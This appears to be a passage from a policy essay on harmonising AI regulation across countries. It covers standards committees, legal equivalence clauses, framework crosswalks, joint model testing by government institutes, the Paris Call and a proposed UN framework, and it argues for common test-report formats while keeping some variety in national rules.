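This history is a good argument against standardising too early, but it is weaker evidence about whether voluntary safety standards would spread. Users had a strong reason to follow the internet's standards because their computers could not connect without them, whereas an AI company can ignore a safety standard and still sell a working product. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that AI depends much less than the internet does on everyone using the same rules.

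Standards bodies may not be faster than legislators either. The EU amended the AI Act in 250 days, while the committee writing standards for it missed both its original deadline and its extended one. These delays weaken the claim about speed, though the committee isn't a pure case of private governance because it has to satisfy EU law as well as its own members.

Critics also worry that large companies will dominate the process. A company can pay specialists to attend every meeting, while a charity may have trouble sending anyone. The consensus rules provide only limited protection against this. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group, after an effort to reconcile different views. Mueller and Yoo describe a committee in which civil society has 15% of the members and most of them object. The committee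 could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agrees and has seriously considered the objections.

One proposal is to require consensus within each group of participants. This would protect charities and consumer groups, but it would let any one group block a standard, as critics thought plug makers did at CENELEC in 1996.

Governments also interfere in standards committees. The Wall Street Journal reported that when a Huawei candidate ran for a leadership post at 3GPP, a body that sets mobile phone standards, other Chinese companies' representatives had to record proof of how they voted. Mueller and Yoo reply that governments would have even more influence over a system they formally controlled, and that companies capture legislators as well. Both points are fair, but voters can replace legislators who set the limit on discrimination too high, and they can't replace the members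 of a standards committee. Private committees are therefore better suited to designing a test than to deciding which score is good enough.

### Accepting compliance with another law

Governments can keep their own rules and write an equivalence clause into the law that accepts compliance with someone else's. California's SB 53, for example, has one for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal version. If it doesn't meet the federal requirements, it also violates California's law.

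This clause avoids duplicate reports without lowering California's standard, but it covers only incident reporting and doesn't let the office accept reports made under the EU code. The federal government also has no general AI law that the office could designate.

Colorado's original AI Act went further by accepting an impact assessment that a company had done for another law, if it was reasonably similar to the one the Act required. The Act also named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as models for managing risk. The legislature repealed the Act before companies could use either provision.

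Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets the EU authorise assessors from countries that have signed an agreement with it, if the assessors meet equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, a Canadian laboratory could check a Canadian company's product for sale in Europe. The laboratory would still apply EU rules, so the company would save on travel and translation but would still have to meet a second set of requirements.

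Under full mutual recognition, each country would accept a product because it meets the other's rules. Both would need similarly strict rules and enough trust in each other's enforcement. Few pairs of countries are close to this for frontier models. Outside the EU, none of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied could offer a binding evaluation duty in exchange.

### Mapping one framework onto another

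A mapping, often called a crosswalk, lists which parts of different frameworks cover the same subject. NIST has produced mappings between its AI risk framework and guidance from Singapore and Japan. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act into a single scheme.

One row of such a scheme might cover risk assessment. It would list the relevant clause of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's "map" and "measure" functions, and Article 9 of the AI Act. A company could then keep one folder of evidence for all three and see which documents were missing.

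Mapping requirements to each other doesn't make them equivalent. An ISO risk assessment that considered only harm to the company would belong in the same row as Article 9 of the AI Act but wouldn't satisfy it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* states that its scheme cannot turn an ISO certificate into conformity with the Act. It also leaves to future work how much duplicated effort the scheme saves on real systems, so the savings are plausible but unmeasured.

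*Position* proposes a label that computers can read. Each AI system would carry a file reporting its bias, energy use and data sources in a fixed format, and each government could apply its own limits to the figures. The proposal is modeled on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Those lists spread without a treaty after a US executive order and government purchasing rules began to require them.

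The comparison shows that a large buyer can spread a common format quite quickly. But a list of components is easier to standardise than a measure of behaviour, because a program either contains a component or doesn't. The proposed core measures also leave out the dangers that most concern regulators of frontier AI, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### Joint tests

Government institutes have begun to test models together. Their network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists ten members: the US, Canada, the UK, France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member.

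The network ran three joint exercises in its first year:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts about a text | Small differences in method can change the results |
| **Early 2025** | Two open models in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts | Safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of the people and models judging the answers |
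| **Mid-2025** | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mostly how to run such tests, since the institutes did not set out to rank the models |

The first lesson is easy to underestimate. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt. One institute allows a single attempt and reports a success rate of about 20%. The other allows ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

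1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

so it reports about 89%. Both institutes are right, but a regulator who saw only the two percentages might think that they had tested different models.

Christoph therefore wants governments to agree on what a test report must contain. Each report would name the exact version of the model and describe the evaluators' access to it, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the statistics they used and the dangers they covered. A regulator in Canberra could then read a report written for Brussels and decide whether it was good enough, without ordering another test. This resembles the common form for plug tests, which lets laboratories report comparable results on plugs of different shapes.

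Christoph also warns that there are few qualified evaluators. This strengthens the case for reusing reports, because a team that is repeating a test for a second government can't examine another model. The shortage also means that several governments may depend on the same few teams.

The exercises so far have mainly improved methods. They haven't given any developer a test result that all ten members must accept, and the network can't make members accept one. But the members can continue this work even when their governments disagree about legislation. The US, for example, remained a member after President Trump revoked the order that required developers to share their test results.

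### Treaties and declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It commits governments to broad principles and lets each decide how to apply them to private companies. A treaty like this can give governments common aims while leaving their rules for developers quite different. Schwab and colleagues point out that eleven countries from outside the organisation helped negotiate the treaty, but none was in Africa or in South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

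On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They did not set deadlines or common limits on risk.

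The US and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, did not sign. Neither did Meta or Google, which makes some of the most capable models. But OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the Call still covers some American models without the US government. The promise to share alerts could be the most useful part, because a warning about a dangerous fault helps even a country with no AI law. Alert sharing will work well only if the signatories agree on which incidents are serious.

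Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN includes China, the US and the many countries that smaller groups leave out, and its member governments have very different reasons for regulating AI.

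According to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), US federal policy aims mainly to win a technological race with China, China directs its companies towards state objectives, and countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan prefer international agreements and non-binding rules. The think tank's report, which had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, recommends that the EU work with this last group. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure for harmonisation among clubs of countries with similar interests, but expects conflicting interests to obstruct it.

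A year is very little time for a detailed global agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House report which argues that meaningful coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. That may be too pessimistic about modest agreements, since the testing network began without such a crisis, but it seems about right for binding limits on what companies in the US and China may build.

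### Which kind of agreement is worth most?

The routes differ in what they can make common:

| Route | Common words | Common tests | Common duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market pressure from the EU** | Sometimes | Sometimes | In practice, where separate versions are expensive |
| **ISO/IEC standards** | Yes | Some methods, few pass marks | Only if a law or contract requires them |
| **SB 53's equivalence clause** | No | No | Accepts federal reporting rules in place of California's |
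| **Mappings** | Shows which terms correspond | No | No |
| **The testing network** | Yes | In development | No |
| **The Paris Call** | Partly | Promised "where appropriate" | Voluntary promises only |
| **The proposed UN framework** | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Common duties would save companies the most work, but they require governments to agree on how much risk to accept. Common tests require much less agreement. Suppose one country bars the release of any model that completes at least 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and another sets the limit at 60%. A model that scores 45% could be released only in the second country, but both governments could use the same test report. Either government could also change its limit later without designing a new test.

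Common tests would not resolve direct contradictions, such as those between Chinese censorship and American demands for accurate answers about history. They would also still require shared terminology, because two laboratories have to agree on what counts as completing a task before they can compare scores. Mappings and terminology standards are therefore more valuable than they look, even though neither makes a model safer by itself.

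### The case for keeping some differences

Full harmonisation could also do harm if everyone adopted the same bad rule. Suppose any one rule has a one in ten chance of failing to cover some serious danger. If five governments copy the same rule, there is a one in ten chance that none of them covers the danger. If they write five rules independently, that chance falls to one in 100,000. Real governments read the same reports and listen to the same companies, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figure would lie in between. Even one government that notices a danger can help the rest, because a developer may well fix the model for everyone.

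Regulators in different places already seem to overlook some of the same problems. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the incident rules in California and the EU that found the same gaps in both. Neither set of rules adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires reports of near misses, or lets officials escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found these gaps across the jurisdictions they studied. If more countries copied the existing rules, they would copy the gaps too.

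Different rules also let governments learn from one another. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the AI Act's influence abroad should be understood in this way, with the Act as one approach among several in an open-ended process rather than a standard for the world. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, write that copying an existing rule keeps the system simple but entrenches that rule, while writing a different one may improve on it but adds to the confusion.

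Experiments are more informative for some kinds of AI than for others. Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier models and California doesn't, but the same few developers sell the same models in both states. If the evaluations make those models safer, Californians will benefit too, so a comparison of the two states will show no difference. Hiring software is a better subject because different employers use different systems under different laws. Researchers could compare how often qualified applicants are turned away in places that require audits and places that don't.

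Differences between national rules add to companies' legal costs, which burden small companies most because they have fewer sales to spread them over. Companies may also move some of their work to wherever the rules are weakest, although this helps them less when a law applies to everything sold in a market, as the AI Act does.

Christoph's proposal could keep most of the benefit of variety with fewer of the drawbacks. Institutes would go on testing models in different ways, since one method may reveal a danger that another misses, but they would report their results in a common format. Countries would also report incidents in a common format, because if one counts every harmful answer and another counts only deaths, nobody can tell from their totals whose rules work better.
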